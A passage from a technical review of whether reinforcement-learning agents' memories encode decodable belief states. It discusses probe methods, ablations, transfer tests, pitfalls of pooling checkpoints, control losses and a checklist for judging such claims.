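| Dynamic bandit, symmetric | 0.19 | 0.21 | 2.38 | 1.09 |
| Dynamic bandit, different payout rates | 0.34 | 0.93 | 3.49 | 1.45 |
| Tiger, 80% growls | 0.08 | 0.31 | 8.04 | 2.92 |
| Tiger, 70% growls | 0.09 | 0.30 | 4.51 | 2.97 |
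| Dynamic Tiger, 80% growls | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| Latent goal cart | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

For the map from belief to layer, the predictive agent had a lower error in every task, by a factor of 1.5 to 6.6. For the map from layer to belief, its error was clearly lower only in the two-armed bandit and the cart. In the dynamic bandits and the Tiger tasks, the belief was at least as easy to recover from the reward-only agent's layer. Kuo and colleagues write in a figure caption that the predictive agent had the lowest errors in both directions on the dynamic bandits, but the figures in their appendix don't support this for the map from layer to belief.

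In these tasks, training on reward alone usually put the belief into the narrow layer along with other details. The predictive agent's layer had fewer of those details. An ordinary probe only maps memory to belief, so it would have missed this difference or favoured the reward-only agent.

The size of the difference is harder to interpret. The error in mapping the belief to the layer depends on the scale of the layer's activations, which the regularisation term constrains only in the predictive agent. If Kuo and colleagues did not put the two layers on a common scale, part of the gap could come from the difference in scale. The errors also can't be read as errors in probability. In the oracle bandit, one of their agents has an error of 0.244 in mapping the layer to the belief, but always giving each lever a probability of 0.1 would produce an average squared error of at most 0.09 per lever.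 The published errors must therefore be sums over the belief's entries or use rescaled beliefs.

The extra details in the reward-only agent's layer may also be useful to it. The same layer feeds the value estimate, and if the training return stops at the end of the episode, the value depends on how many steps remain. In the oracle bandit, an agent that knows the winning lever can expect a discounted return of 22.6 with five steps left and 5 with one step left. Its belief about the levers is the same in both cases, so no map from the belief could reproduce a layer that also encodes the number of steps left.

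### The recurrent layer before and after training

The network recomputes the narrow layer from the recurrent layer at each step rather than carrying it forward as memory. The recurrent layer gave a different result.

In the two-armed bandit, the error in mapping the belief to the recurrent layer was 11.43 hundredths for the reward-only agent and 21.37 for the predictive agent. In the Tiger task with 70% growls, the errors were 18.18 for the reward-only agent and 36.56 for the predictive agent. The predictive agent had the lower error in the dynamic bandits, with 4.86 against 10.26 in the symmetric version, but no agent's recurrent layer came close to holding only the belief. The predictive loss and the regularisation produced a compact summary in the narrow layer, while the recurrent layer kept many details of the history.

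By contrast, the errors in mapping from the recurrent layer to the belief were low in nearly every trained agent. In the two-armed bandit they were also low before training. Kuo and colleagues attribute this to the effect described earlier, in which a large mapping network computes the belief from a stored history. An experimenter who probed only the recurrent layer with such a network would have found a belief in the untrained agent as well as in both trained ones.

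### Where only the predictive agent did well

The two agents' returns differed in the dynamic Tiger with 70% growls and in the oracle bandit.

The dynamic Tiger task is difficult because the evidence goes out of date. If growls are 70% accurate and an agent hears one left growl after another, its belief that the tiger is on the left goes from 0.70 to 0.82, 0.88 and 0.90, and can never exceed 0.924. At that limit, opening the right-hand door is worth only 1.7 on average, assuming the tiger doesn't move before the door opens. With 80% accurate growls, the limit is 0.964 and opening the door is worth 6.1. An agent in the 70% task therefore gains little from opening a door at the right time and loses a lot from opening one too early.

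Only the predictive agent approached the optimal return in the harder task. The error in mapping the belief to the narrow layer was 0.0710 for the reward-only agent and 0.0230 for the predictive one. This gap was no larger than in the easier dynamic Tiger task, where the two agents' returns did not differ, so the mapping error alone doesn't explain why the reward-only agent failed.

The agents differed more clearly on the oracle bandit. The predictive agent learned the optimal policy. The reward-only agent learned to pull the oracle lever first but used the information inconsistently. Its error was 6.45 hundredths when mapping its narrow layer to the belief and 51.29 in the other direction, compared with 0.08 and 2.33 for the predictive agent.

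However, the reward-only agent's recurrent layer mapped to the belief with an average error of only 0.51, although this varied widely between runs. In most runs, the memory therefore seems to have contained the winning lever's number, which was then lost or garbled between the memory and the narrow layer. This step is hard because the inputs for levers 3 and 4 differ only in whether the oracle paid 0.3 or 0.4, and the next layer has to turn that small difference into a choice between two unrelated actions. A loss for predicting reward gives direct feedback on this step, because it compares the predicted reward with the actual reward of 5 or 1 after each pull.

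Kuo and colleagues also varied the size of the predictive agent's narrow layer in this task from 1 to 32. At sizes of one and two, the return was poor and the mapping errors were high. At larger sizes, all the errors stayed low, even when the layer was much larger than the task required. The regularisation term probably helps, since it penalises the network for using extra coordinates.

### Transfer to related tasks

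In the first transfer test, Kuo and colleagues trained both agents on the dynamic Tiger with 70% growls, then tested them without further training on the version with 80% growls. The predictive agent had an average return of −15.94 (±3.82) and the reward-only agent −25.56 (±1.80). They conclude that the better representation captured the belief update that the two tasks share.

The choice of source task weakens this conclusion. It was the one where the reward-only agent had already failed to reach a near-optimal return, so the test compares a good policy with a worse one. A test that started from a task both agents had solved would give better evidence about generalisation.

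The correct update also differs between the two tasks. After two left growls, the belief should be 0.92 in the new task, but an agent that kept the old update would have a belief of 0.82. It would be too cautious and would listen for longer than necessary, with a penalty of 1 per step. Transfer in the opposite direction would make the agent overconfident, and the penalty for opening the wrong door is 100. Keeping the old update is therefore less harmful in the direction that Kuo and colleagues tested.

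The returns also suggest that caution may explain much of the result. An agent that only listened would have a discounted return of −15.7 over 30 steps and −17.4 over 40, the shortest and longest episodes in this task. If the reported returns are discounted, as the task description implies, the predictive agent did no better than this listening agent, which needs no belief. Kuo and colleagues call −15.94 near-optimal, which would mean that the optimal policy gains little or nothing from opening doors here. The reward-only agent's lower return would then come mostly from opening doors when it shouldn't have.

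The second transfer test used the oracle bandit. Both agents first trained on tasks where the winning lever was one of levers 1 to 5, then on tasks where it was one of levers 6 to 10. The predictive agent learned the new tasks significantly faster. This is better evidence of transfer, because no fixed policy does well in the new tasks and the agent has to read oracle payouts it has never seen. But the reward-only agent again started from a task it had trouble learning.

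### What the ablations separate

The predictive agent differs from the reward-only agent in more than its loss. Its recurrent layer receives no reward gradient, and its narrow layer is probabilistic and regularised. Kuo and colleagues trained two further versions to separate these factors.

| Agent | Predictive loss | Reward gradient reaches the recurrent layer | Regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
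| Reward-only | no | yes | no |
| Predictive | yes | no | yes |
| Predictive, no regularisation | yes | no | no |
| Predictive, joint training | yes | yes | yes |

Removing the regularisation usually made the belief harder to recover from the narrow layer. The error in predicting the belief from the layer rose from 1.77 to 4.21 hundredths in the two-armed bandit, from 0.24 to 1.75 in the cart, and from 0.08 to 24.4 in the oracle bandit. The error in predicting the layer from the belief hardly changed in the oracle bandit (2.33 to 2.64) and fell from 13.16 to 3.22 in the cart. This is surprising, because the regularisation penalises storing details, which should mainly reduce the error in predicting the layer from the belief.

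The variances may explain this. Without the regularisation term, the network can shrink them almost to zero and represent ten levers by tiny differences between the means. The network's own decoders could still distinguish these differences, but a separate mapping network might not. The error from belief to layer would look small because all the layer's values are close together. The output test fits this explanation. When Kuo and colleagues replaced the oracle-bandit agent's narrow layer with values reconstructed from the belief, the difference in return was 0.59 without regularisation and 0.03 with it. Small errors in the layer would have large effects if the differences between the means are also small.

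In the dynamic Tiger with 70% growls, removing the regularisation raised the corresponding difference from 1.8 to 32 (±22). Given the wide spread between runs, some probably failed while others didn't.

Joint training lets the reward gradient shape the recurrent layer along with the predictive loss. Kuo and colleagues found that this didn't improve the match with the belief, and concluded that the predictive loss mainly accounts for the better representations. This fits most of the tasks, but in the two-armed bandit, joint training lowered all four errors. That may be because it is the only task here whose reference state shows how much time has passed, since it counts the pulls of each lever. In the Tiger tasks, the oracle bandit and the cart, joint training raised the average error in mapping the belief to the layer, for example from 2.30 to 4.62 in the hardest Tiger task and from 2.33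 to 4.18 in the oracle bandit. The reward gradient would have this effect if it adds information about the remaining time, which the value estimate needs and the belief lacks. The differences are often smaller than the spread between runs, so this remains a guess. Adding the step number to the reference state would test it.

The joint-training ablation shows that the agent can develop a belief-like narrow layer without training its recurrent layer and policy separately. The other ablation shows that the predictive loss without regularisation isn't enough in every task. Neither isolates the effect of the predictive loss, which would require adding it to the reward-only agent and changing nothing else. Adding only the regularised layer to the reward-only agent would also help, since the penalty alone might remove some of the extra details. The ablation results are mostly mapping errors, so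 it isn't clear how much each component contributes to the predictive agent's higher return on the two hard tasks.

### A cleaner comparison that measured only return

Baisero and Amato (2020), in *Learning Complementary Representations of the Past using Auxiliary Tasks*, ran almost exactly the first of these missing comparisons, but did not probe the memory. Their baseline is a GRU trained on reward alone. In one version, the same GRU also learns to predict the next observation and reward. They treat the reward as a category instead of a number, which makes it easier to predict. The prediction model also contains a probabilistic layer, but that layer represents the outcome of the next step and not the history, so the GRU's memory has no regularised bottleneck.

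In the other version, the agent has two GRUs, one trained on reward and one on prediction. Each loss uses the outputs of both GRUs but sends gradients only to its own GRU. This is meant to let the reward-trained GRU learn what the other doesn't already provide. The second GRU also gives the agent more memory, which could help even without the change in training.

Baisero and Amato also compared agents that see only the last one, two or four steps, and an agent that receives the exact belief instead of a learned memory. They used three tasks and averaged 40 training runs for each agent. One task allows many kinds of memory, another requires remembering something for a moderate time, and the third is considerably larger and slightly random. Both versions with the predictive loss consistently had higher returns than the reward-only agents and the agent with the exact belief.

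No memory can contain more useful information about the environment state than the belief. The agents with a predictive loss must therefore have performed better because their memories were easier for a policy network to learn from within the training time. Baisero and Amato similarly suggest that the predictive loss gives the memory a richer structure that the policy can use. For example, a policy network that receives a list of probabilities for hundreds of states has to learn which states call for the same action, while a network trained to predict rewards may already have grouped those states.

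This complicates the usual explanation that predictive losses help by bringing the memory closer to the belief. If an agent can beat one that has the exact belief, a higher return isn't evidence of a closer match. Running the two-way test on these GRUs would have shown whether the ones with the highest returns also had the memories closest to the belief.

Baisero and Amato rejected one other possible loss, reconstructing the past history, because it requires far more information than the belief contains.

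### Comparisons from 2026

Of the 2026 comparisons, *When Does Reward Teach State?* has the best controls and measures both return and memory. It reports return as a fraction of the best achievable success rate, which it computes exactly. In the counting task with five remainders, an extra input revealed the hidden state 10% of the time. As described earlier, a loss for predicting this input raised the score of a linear probe by about 0.09. On episode lengths seen in training, the agent with the loss earned 0.93 of the optimum and the agent without it earned 0.90. On episodes of 65 to 128 steps, two to four times longer than any in training, they earned 0.80 and 0.61. Most of the gain on the training lengths came from the extra input without the loss, so the benefit of the loss appears mainly when the network has to keep counting for longer than it did in training.

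A loss that predicted the ordinary input symbol at each step did not improve the return in two simpler counting tasks and sometimes lowered it. The symbols in these tasks don't depend on the hidden state, so predicting them doesn't require the agent to track that state. The same study tested a loss that trains the network on the true state. This had almost no effect on return with two or three remainders, where reward alone already taught the agent to count. With eleven remainders, reward alone reached 0.46 of the optimum, and adding the loss raised this by 0.43.

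*State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, also measures return and memory, but its added loss is closer to training on the true state than to predicting observations. At each step, the agent learns to produce a short text with its position and heading, the goal, the current subgoal, whether its last action brought it closer, and what it is carrying. The progress label comes from the agent's own value estimates, but most labels come from the simulator, including the goal, which the agent never sees. Training therefore gives the agent information that a predictive loss on its own observations couldn't provide.

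The comparison covers 60 grid-world tasks in four groups of 15, with ten runs per task. The agent sees a 5 × 5 window of a 9 × 9 grid and has to work out the goal and the rules for making objects. When the goal object was already on the grid, agents with and without the predictive loss did equally well. When the agent had to make the object and then reach it or pick it up, the loss helped in all 15 tasks. When it had to place one object beside another, the loss helped in 40% of the tasks, and neither agent succeeded in the rest. Neither could solve tasks that required lining up objects first.

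The study probes the memory by measuring description length. A probe trains on a small part of the data and predicts the next part, then trains on both parts and predicts the one after, and so on. Its errors are measured in bits, and the total is low only if the probe can read the variable after seeing little data. This distinguishes a variable that is easy to read out from one that a probe recovers only with a lot of training, which a final accuracy score may not do. By this measure, whether the target was visible and which subgoal the agent had reached were both easier to read from the agents trained with the full text loss than from those trained on reward alone.

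The benefit depended on what the text contained. Agents that described only the goal and subgoal had low returns in two tasks that the full loss solved, and the probe couldn't easily read from their memories whether the target was visible. Agents that described only their position and last action did well in both. The study doesn't compute a reference belief, so it can't show whether the text expresses the right degree of confidence. Also, its main agent is a transformer with a cache of past activations, not a recurrent network. The study shows learning curves for a GRU in two tasks, which is little evidence for its claim that the loss works with any type of memory.

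*SkyNet* (2026) probes a planning agent in a card game where some cards lie face down. It uses linear regression to compare the latent state of a baseline agent with that of an agent trained with added outputs. These outputs encourage the latent state to keep hidden information relevant to the outcome, but don't require the agent to reconstruct a belief explicitly. Only the version that also conditions its latent state on the player's own perspective had a positive R² for both hidden-card variables. That version also better represented variables at least partly visible to the player, such as the number of face-down cards (0.845 against 0.748) and the sum of the visible cards (0.539 against 0.477).

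For the other hidden variables, *SkyNet* reports that the added outputs made R² less negative. For example, R² for the player's true lead was −0.334, compared with −1.062 for the baseline. Both scores are below zero, so neither shows that the probe could recover the lead, and they may differ only in how badly each probe overfitted. The game's hidden cards would make it a good setting for testing whether an agent represents degrees of confidence, but a regression on the cards' true values doesn't test this.

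## Judging whether decodable belief tracks performance

Researchers often summarise their results by saying that agents with more decodable beliefs perform better. This could mean four different things, and evidence for one may give little support to the others.

| Claim | Experiment that tests it |
|---|---|
| Decodability rises with return during training | Save copies of an agent throughout training, probe them all on the same histories, and repeat for several training runs |
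| Agents that end with higher returns have more decodable beliefs | Train many agents independently for the same time, and compare one probe score and one return per agent |
| Raising decodability raises return | Change the training so that decodability rises, and include a control that changes the training in a similar way without raising decodability |
| The agent uses the decoded belief | Change the belief in a trained agent's memory, and check whether its actions change as the new belief requires |

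Suppose a Tiger agent's memory has two groups of coordinates. The output layer reads a tally of growls from the first group and ignores the second. The probe decodes the belief from the second group. If both groups improve during training, decodability rises with return, and the agents that train best end with high decodability and high return. But erasing the coordinates that the probe reads would not change any of the agent's actions.

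An agent can also use its belief but gain nothing from a more decodable one. To act optimally in Tiger, an agent only has to distinguish a lead of two growls from smaller leads. Once its memory does this reliably, a more precise belief can't raise the return.

Lambrechts and colleagues measured mutual information and return throughout training and across five types of recurrent cell. Their results are evidence about the trend during training and, to a lesser extent, about which agents end up performing better. They go further in their conclusion, stating that a cell's ability to reproduce the belief "conditions the performance of its policy" and suggesting that enforcing high mutual information would raise the return. They leave that experiment to future work, so the causal claim is still a hypothesis.

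Comparing finished agents also takes more training runs than most studies have. Lambrechts and colleagues trained four networks for each of five cell types, which gives 20 independent networks per task. A correlation across all 20 has to exceed about 0.44 to be significant at the 5% level, and one across the four networks of a single cell type has to exceed 0.95. Probing each network at many points in training doesn't increase the number of independent networks.

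### How pooling checkpoints misleads

A checkpoint is a copy of an agent saved at some point in training. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Stage of training | Agent A, bits | Agent A, return | Agent B, bits | Agent B, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Middle | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| End | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Over all six checkpoints, the correlation between bits and return is 0.96, but it comes entirely from both quantities rising during training. Agent B has one more bit than agent A at every stage and never earns a higher return. At the end of training, A has 5 bits and B has 6, and both earn a return of 4.

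Pooling can even hide a relationship in the opposite direction. If agent A earned 0.5 more at every stage, the agent with fewer bits would always perform better, yet the pooled correlation would still be 0.90.

To remove the effect of training stage, the experimenter can subtract from each measurement the average over all agents at the same checkpoint, then correlate the remainders. In the table, the remaining returns are all zero, so the correlation is undefined. In the version where agent A earns 0.5 more, the correlation becomes −1. Any margin of error should come from resampling whole training runs, because checkpoints from the same run resemble each other.

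Lambrechts and colleagues pool checkpoints this way when they calculate correlations, and calculating them separately for each cell type doesn't remove the effect of training stage.

Even within one run, a probe score and a return that rise together are weak evidence of a connection, because almost anything that changes steadily during training, including the number of weight updates, will correlate with return. The timing of sudden changes is more informative. If a T-Maze agent goes from random turns to correct ones within a few hundred episodes, a probe should be able to decode the layout at the last corridor cell by the time the turns are correct. If the layout becomes decodable only later, the improvement can't have depended on the information in the form that the probe reads.

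### What can raise both at once

Training time is the most obvious common cause of higher decodability and higher return, and it can keep raising decodability after return has stopped changing. In the T-Maze, the information about the maze in the agent's memory kept increasing long after the agent had reached the optimal policy.

Memory capacity can also confound the relationship between decodable belief and performance. A larger network may be easier to train and so get higher return, and probes decode more from a larger network even when its weights are random. To control for this, the experimenter can compare agents of the same size, or subtract the score that the same probe gets on an untrained copy. But if an agent fails because its memory is too small to hold the relevant part of the belief, capacity affects return through the belief, and correcting for it would remove the effect of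 interest.

An agent's performance and the decodability of its beliefs can both rise because of the histories it visits, as in the T-Maze, where a better policy reaches more states. Scoring all agents on a shared set of histories that no single agent generated avoids this problem.

But this remedy puts agents in situations they would not have reached themselves, where their memories may encode the same information differently. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) deals with a similar problem in drones, where another controller sometimes takes over temporarily from the recurrent network. The study fits linear probes to the network's memory on uninterrupted flights from 250 random seeds and tests them on 250 others. A lower score after an interruption could mean that the memory has lost information or that it now encodes it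 differently. The study therefore corrects the score gap by subtracting the extra error that the probe from uninterrupted flights makes on interrupted ones.

When comparing agents on shared histories, an experimenter can both run the old probe on the memory states from those histories and fit a new probe to them. If only the new probe succeeds, the memory states still contain the information but encode it differently.

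### Predicting first, then learning to act

Most agents learn their memory and their policy together, which makes it hard to tell which of the two limits the return. Kwon, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Future Prediction Can be a Strong Evidence of Good History Representation*, separated them. Their training alternates between two phases:

1. A summarising network reads the history and produces a vector, which plays the role of the memory state. A second network takes this vector and the next actions and forecasts the observations that follow. Both learn only from the forecast errors.
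2. The summarising network stays frozen while a policy network learns from reward to choose actions based on the vector. The new episodes join the data for the next round of forecasting.

Kwon and colleagues don't pass reward gradients to the network that summarises the history. They include the reward in the observation as a category, such as "positive" or "negative", so the forecasts cover it too. The summarising network is usually a transformer, and in some experiments a GRU. They use the forecast error to measure how well the summary captures the predictive belief, and don't probe for a belief over environment states.

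The first experiment used a grid world where the agent has to find a target it can't see. The agent knows its own coordinates and gets a noisy signal of whether its last move brought it closer. Checkpoints with lower forecast errors had higher returns, but this comparison uses checkpoints from training, so it has the pooling problem.

The evidence is better in two card games that test memory. In Repeat Previous, the agent has to name the suit of the card dealt k steps earlier. In Autoencode, it watches a sequence of cards and then names their suits in reverse order. Kwon and colleagues trained policies on summarising networks that differed in forecasting skill, then compared the policies after they converged. Lower forecast error was strongly correlated with higher return, and no agent with a high forecast error had a high return. The paper plots this relationship but gives no correlation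 coefficient.

In Repeat Previous, the transformer learned to forecast perfectly for k up to 64, while the GRU struggled beyond k = 10, so the type of network could explain part of the correlation. But returns also varied widely between runs of the same method. Kwon and colleagues attribute this mainly to how well the model learned to forecast rewards during pre-training, and the best runs had perfect forecasts and the maximum return of 1. These runs all used the same architecture, so capacity can't explain the variation between them.

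In these games, the relationship is almost guaranteed. Suppose an Autoencode agent remembers a fraction f of the suits and nothing about the others, and that all four suits are equally likely. It names a remembered suit correctly and guesses the rest, so it is right for f + (1 − f)/4 of the cards. Each of the N cards pays 1/N for a correct answer and −1/N for a wrong one, which gives

return = 1.5f − 0.5.

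The forecasting network has to predict whether a randomly chosen suit will turn out to be correct. It makes no error for remembered cards. For forgotten ones, the best forecast is a probability of 1/4, with an expected log loss of 0.56. The average loss L is therefore 0.56(1 − f), and

return = 1 − 2.67L.

The points would lie on a straight line because predicting the reward of every answer is the same as knowing which answer is right. The correlation confirms that the policy network could use the summary, but the correlation would not hold in tasks where choosing well takes more than recall.

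### Accurate forecasts with poor returns

Kwon and colleagues then tested three longer games: Battleship, Minesweeper and Concentration. In these games, the forecasts on the agent's own data were often accurate even though the policy hardly improved.

In the hardest version of Minesweeper, they trained the forecasting networks with a simple rule in place of a learned policy. The rule picks the action for which the forecasting network predicts the highest immediate reward. This rule reached an average return of 0.1186. They then froze the summarising network and trained new policies on top of it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that updates a policy using batches of episodes. The final return depended strongly on the batch size, because small batches give noisy estimates of which actions were good.

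All of these agents had the same summary of the history, so any probe would give them the same score on the same histories, yet their returns differed. This is direct evidence that a good memory isn't enough for a good return. Correlating probe scores with returns across these agents would show no relationship.

In Concentration, where players turn over pairs of cards to find matches, forecast accuracy and performance can also differ. With the game's original observations, the network forecast the view of the cards well but the next reward poorly. In the hardest version, the agent never got past the early part of the game. Kwon and colleagues suspect that the many irrelevant details in each observation made the reward hard to learn. The average forecast error would be low in this case, even though the reward forecast, which affects the agent's choices, was poor. When they simplified the observations,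 an agent trained on batches of 200 episodes learned steadily, but one trained on batches of 50 did no better than random guessing in the hardest version.

Forecast accuracy on an agent's own data can also mislead. A weak agent sees only the opening of a game, so its forecasts may be accurate there and useless later. Kwon and colleagues point out that such an agent rarely reaches new situations, which limits both its memory and its policy.

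In their last experiments, the agent controlled simulated robots using noisy readings that left out velocities. These tasks need only a short memory. With batches of 30 episodes, agents with a separately trained summary did better than agents trained end to end, where reward gradients shaped the whole network. With batches of 200, end-to-end training came closer to matching them but took longer. Larger batches reduce noise in the training signal without adding to what the agent observes, so much of the summary's advantage probably came from easier optimisation.

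### Control losses

A predictive loss can raise return for reasons largely unrelated to the belief. It gives less noisy feedback than reward, and it also trains the layers that process observations, which an agent needs regardless of what it remembers. *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain* (2023) reports that such objectives improve and stabilise learning. Easier optimisation would also explain why Baisero and Amato's agents outperformed one that received the exact belief.

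Training on the true state leaves the same ambiguity. Wang and colleagues argue that it can give a stronger learning signal than rewards or observation prediction, so better performance could come from easier optimisation, more accurate beliefs, or both.

A control loss can separate the two explanations. It should train the same network at every step, with gradients of about the same size, but have a target that the network can predict without the belief. In the Tiger task, the experimenter could compare these losses:

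| Added loss | What the network needs to predict the target | What a gain in return would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the growl just heard | The current observation | Frequent feedback and better input layers help |
| Forecast the next reading of an unrelated wandering variable | A running average of past readings | Practice at remembering helps, whatever the content |
| Forecast the next growl | The belief about the tiger | One of the above, or the belief itself |

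If reproducing the last growl raises the return as much as forecasting the next one, easier optimisation is enough to explain the gain. If only the forecasting loss raises both return and decodability, the belief is a much more likely cause. Training the memory to keep the unrelated variable tests whether learning to retain any information for several steps makes the task easier to learn.

Shuffled targets, such as the next growl from a different episode, make a poor control. The network can learn only how common each growl is, and after that the loss just adds noise. If the noise slows learning, the comparison will overstate the benefit of the real predictive loss.

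*When Does Reward Teach State?* found no gain in return from a loss for predicting ordinary input symbols, which works like a control. But the paper tested this loss on simpler counting tasks than the one where a predictive loss helped, so the two results aren't a matched comparison.

Lambrechts and colleagues propose training the memory for high mutual information with the belief. As a control in their own tasks, an experimenter could apply the same objective to the belief about the irrelevant wandering variables. Mutual information would rise in both cases, but the return should rise only when the information is about the maze.

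### When to expect a link

Decodability did not track performance in three results. Hennig and colleagues decoded much of the belief from networks with random weights. Their two-unit networks estimated value well, although probes recovered little of the belief. Kuo and colleagues found agents that earned nearly equal returns even though their narrow layers matched the belief to different degrees.

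The link between decodable belief and performance held on tasks where the agent must gather information and then act on it, such as the oracle bandit and the Varying Mountain Hike. Wang and colleagues report gains from training on state information in image-based tasks that require active information seeking, long-term memory and inference about an uncertain state.

The difference depends partly on how much an error in the belief costs. In the oracle bandit, suppose the agent pulls the oracle lever and then remembers the winning lever with probability p, and otherwise keeps pulling a wrong one. The oracle pays 0.55 on average, and the five remaining pulls pay 5 or 1 each, so the expected total is

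0.55 + 5 × (5p + 1 − p) = 5.55 + 20p.

If p falls by 0.1, the agent loses 2 points out of a possible 25.55. In the ordinary two-armed bandit, an imprecise belief reduces the reward much less, because it is most likely to make the agent choose the wrong lever when the two payout rates are close. If the rates are 0.55 and 0.50, for example, each mistake lowers the expected reward by only 0.05.

An agent that performs poorly is still likely to have a decodable belief when that belief depends on a few recent inputs, as in the conditioning tasks, because even a network with random weights preserves those inputs. An agent is likely to perform well without a decodable belief when reward depends on only a small part of the belief and the network is small or nothing else in training makes it keep the rest. If all the agents are close to the maximum return, their returns can differ only slightly, however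 much decodability varies.

### Testing whether the agent uses the belief

One test of whether an agent uses a decoded belief needs only the agent's recorded behaviour. The experimenter decodes a belief at each step, works out the best action for it, and checks whether the agent took that action. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does this with language models that navigate grids. It decodes a map of the grid from the model's internal activations and compares the model's moves with the best moves on that map. Using several of the most probable maps, up to ten, accounted for a larger share of the moves than using only the most probable one. According to the study, this suggests that the model's actions resemble planning under uncertainty.

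Agreement between an agent's actions and its decoded belief is weak evidence that the agent uses that belief. When the decoded belief is accurate, the best action under it is usually also the best under the reference belief, so an agent that acts well by some other method would agree with both. The informative steps are those where the best action differs between the two beliefs. For example, if a Tiger agent has heard one more growl from one side than the other but the probe decodes a belief of 0.97, the agent should open a door too early if it uses the decoded belief.

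A probe's result also depends on when it reads the memory. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) decodes an agent's position in a grid with 39 possible locations, before and after the model writes out its reasoning. The probe identified the exact location 34.8% of the time before the reasoning and 13.1% afterwards, compared with 2.6% for guessing. The goal-directedness study suggests that spatial information may become harder to decode because the model shifts towards information more relevant to choosing an action. If that is right, lower probe accuracy just before the action doesn't imply a worse decision.

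The choice of measure also strongly affects the position scores. Before the reasoning, the most probable location was exactly right in only about a third of cases, but it was within one cell of the true location in 95.5%.

Editing the memory, as in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, is the most direct test of whether an agent uses its decodable belief. If an edit lowers a Tiger agent's decoded belief from 0.97 to 0.85, the agent should listen instead of opening a door, and random edits of the same size should have this effect less often. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar method, adding an internal vector that encodes the belief the model did not act on to its activations, then rescaling them to their original length. This shifted the model's choice towards that belief significantly more often than the 50% expected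 by chance. If an edit has no effect, the agent may still be using the belief, because the same information can be in several places. In the goal-directedness study, replacing activations changed the model's actions only when the researchers did it in all layers at once and at certain positions in the text. In a recurrent agent, the experimenter should therefore edit every vector that the network carries forward, including both layers of a two-layer network and both of the vectors that an LSTM keeps. The edited memory should also resemble states that the agent reaches on its own.

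### A checklist for reading a claim

1. What did the researchers vary? Saved checkpoints can show only a trend during training, and a set of finished agents can show only which ones are better. Evidence of cause requires a change to the training, and evidence of use requires a change to the memory.
2. What does each dot in the scatter plot represent? If it is a checkpoint, count the independent training runs, and look for a comparison between agents at the same stage.
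3. Is the agent ever uncertain, and does the best action depend on how uncertain it is? If not, the probe may be decoding only the true state.
4. Did all agents receive the same histories for probing? If each one produced its own, a better policy may have raised the score by visiting more states.
5. Do the probe score and the return come from the same version of the agent? Some benchmarks report the best average return at any point in training. Kwon and colleagues found that this figure could reach 0.5 for an agent whose returns fluctuated widely, and reported the average of the latest 5,000 episodes instead.
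6. What does the probe score on an untrained network of the same size?
7. What does the probe score when the target is a wrong belief? *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses two such controls. One assigns the correct beliefs to the wrong memory states at random, and the other replaces them with random probability distributions. A probe that does well on either is fitting noise.
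8. Could a simpler belief explain the score? The same study checks whether the full belief is equally decodable when the input sequences preserve only short-range patterns. For a recurrent agent, the experimenter can compute a second belief from only the last few observations and see whether the memory matches the full one better.
9. Does the score cover the variables that affect reward, or is it mostly about variables that the agent can ignore?
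10. Was there room for the returns to differ? Agents that all play almost perfectly can't show whether a better belief helps.
11. If an added loss raised both decodability and return, did a control loss with an unrelated target raise the return too?
12. If the researchers edited the memory, did the action change in the direction that the new belief requires, and more often than after a random edit of the same size?
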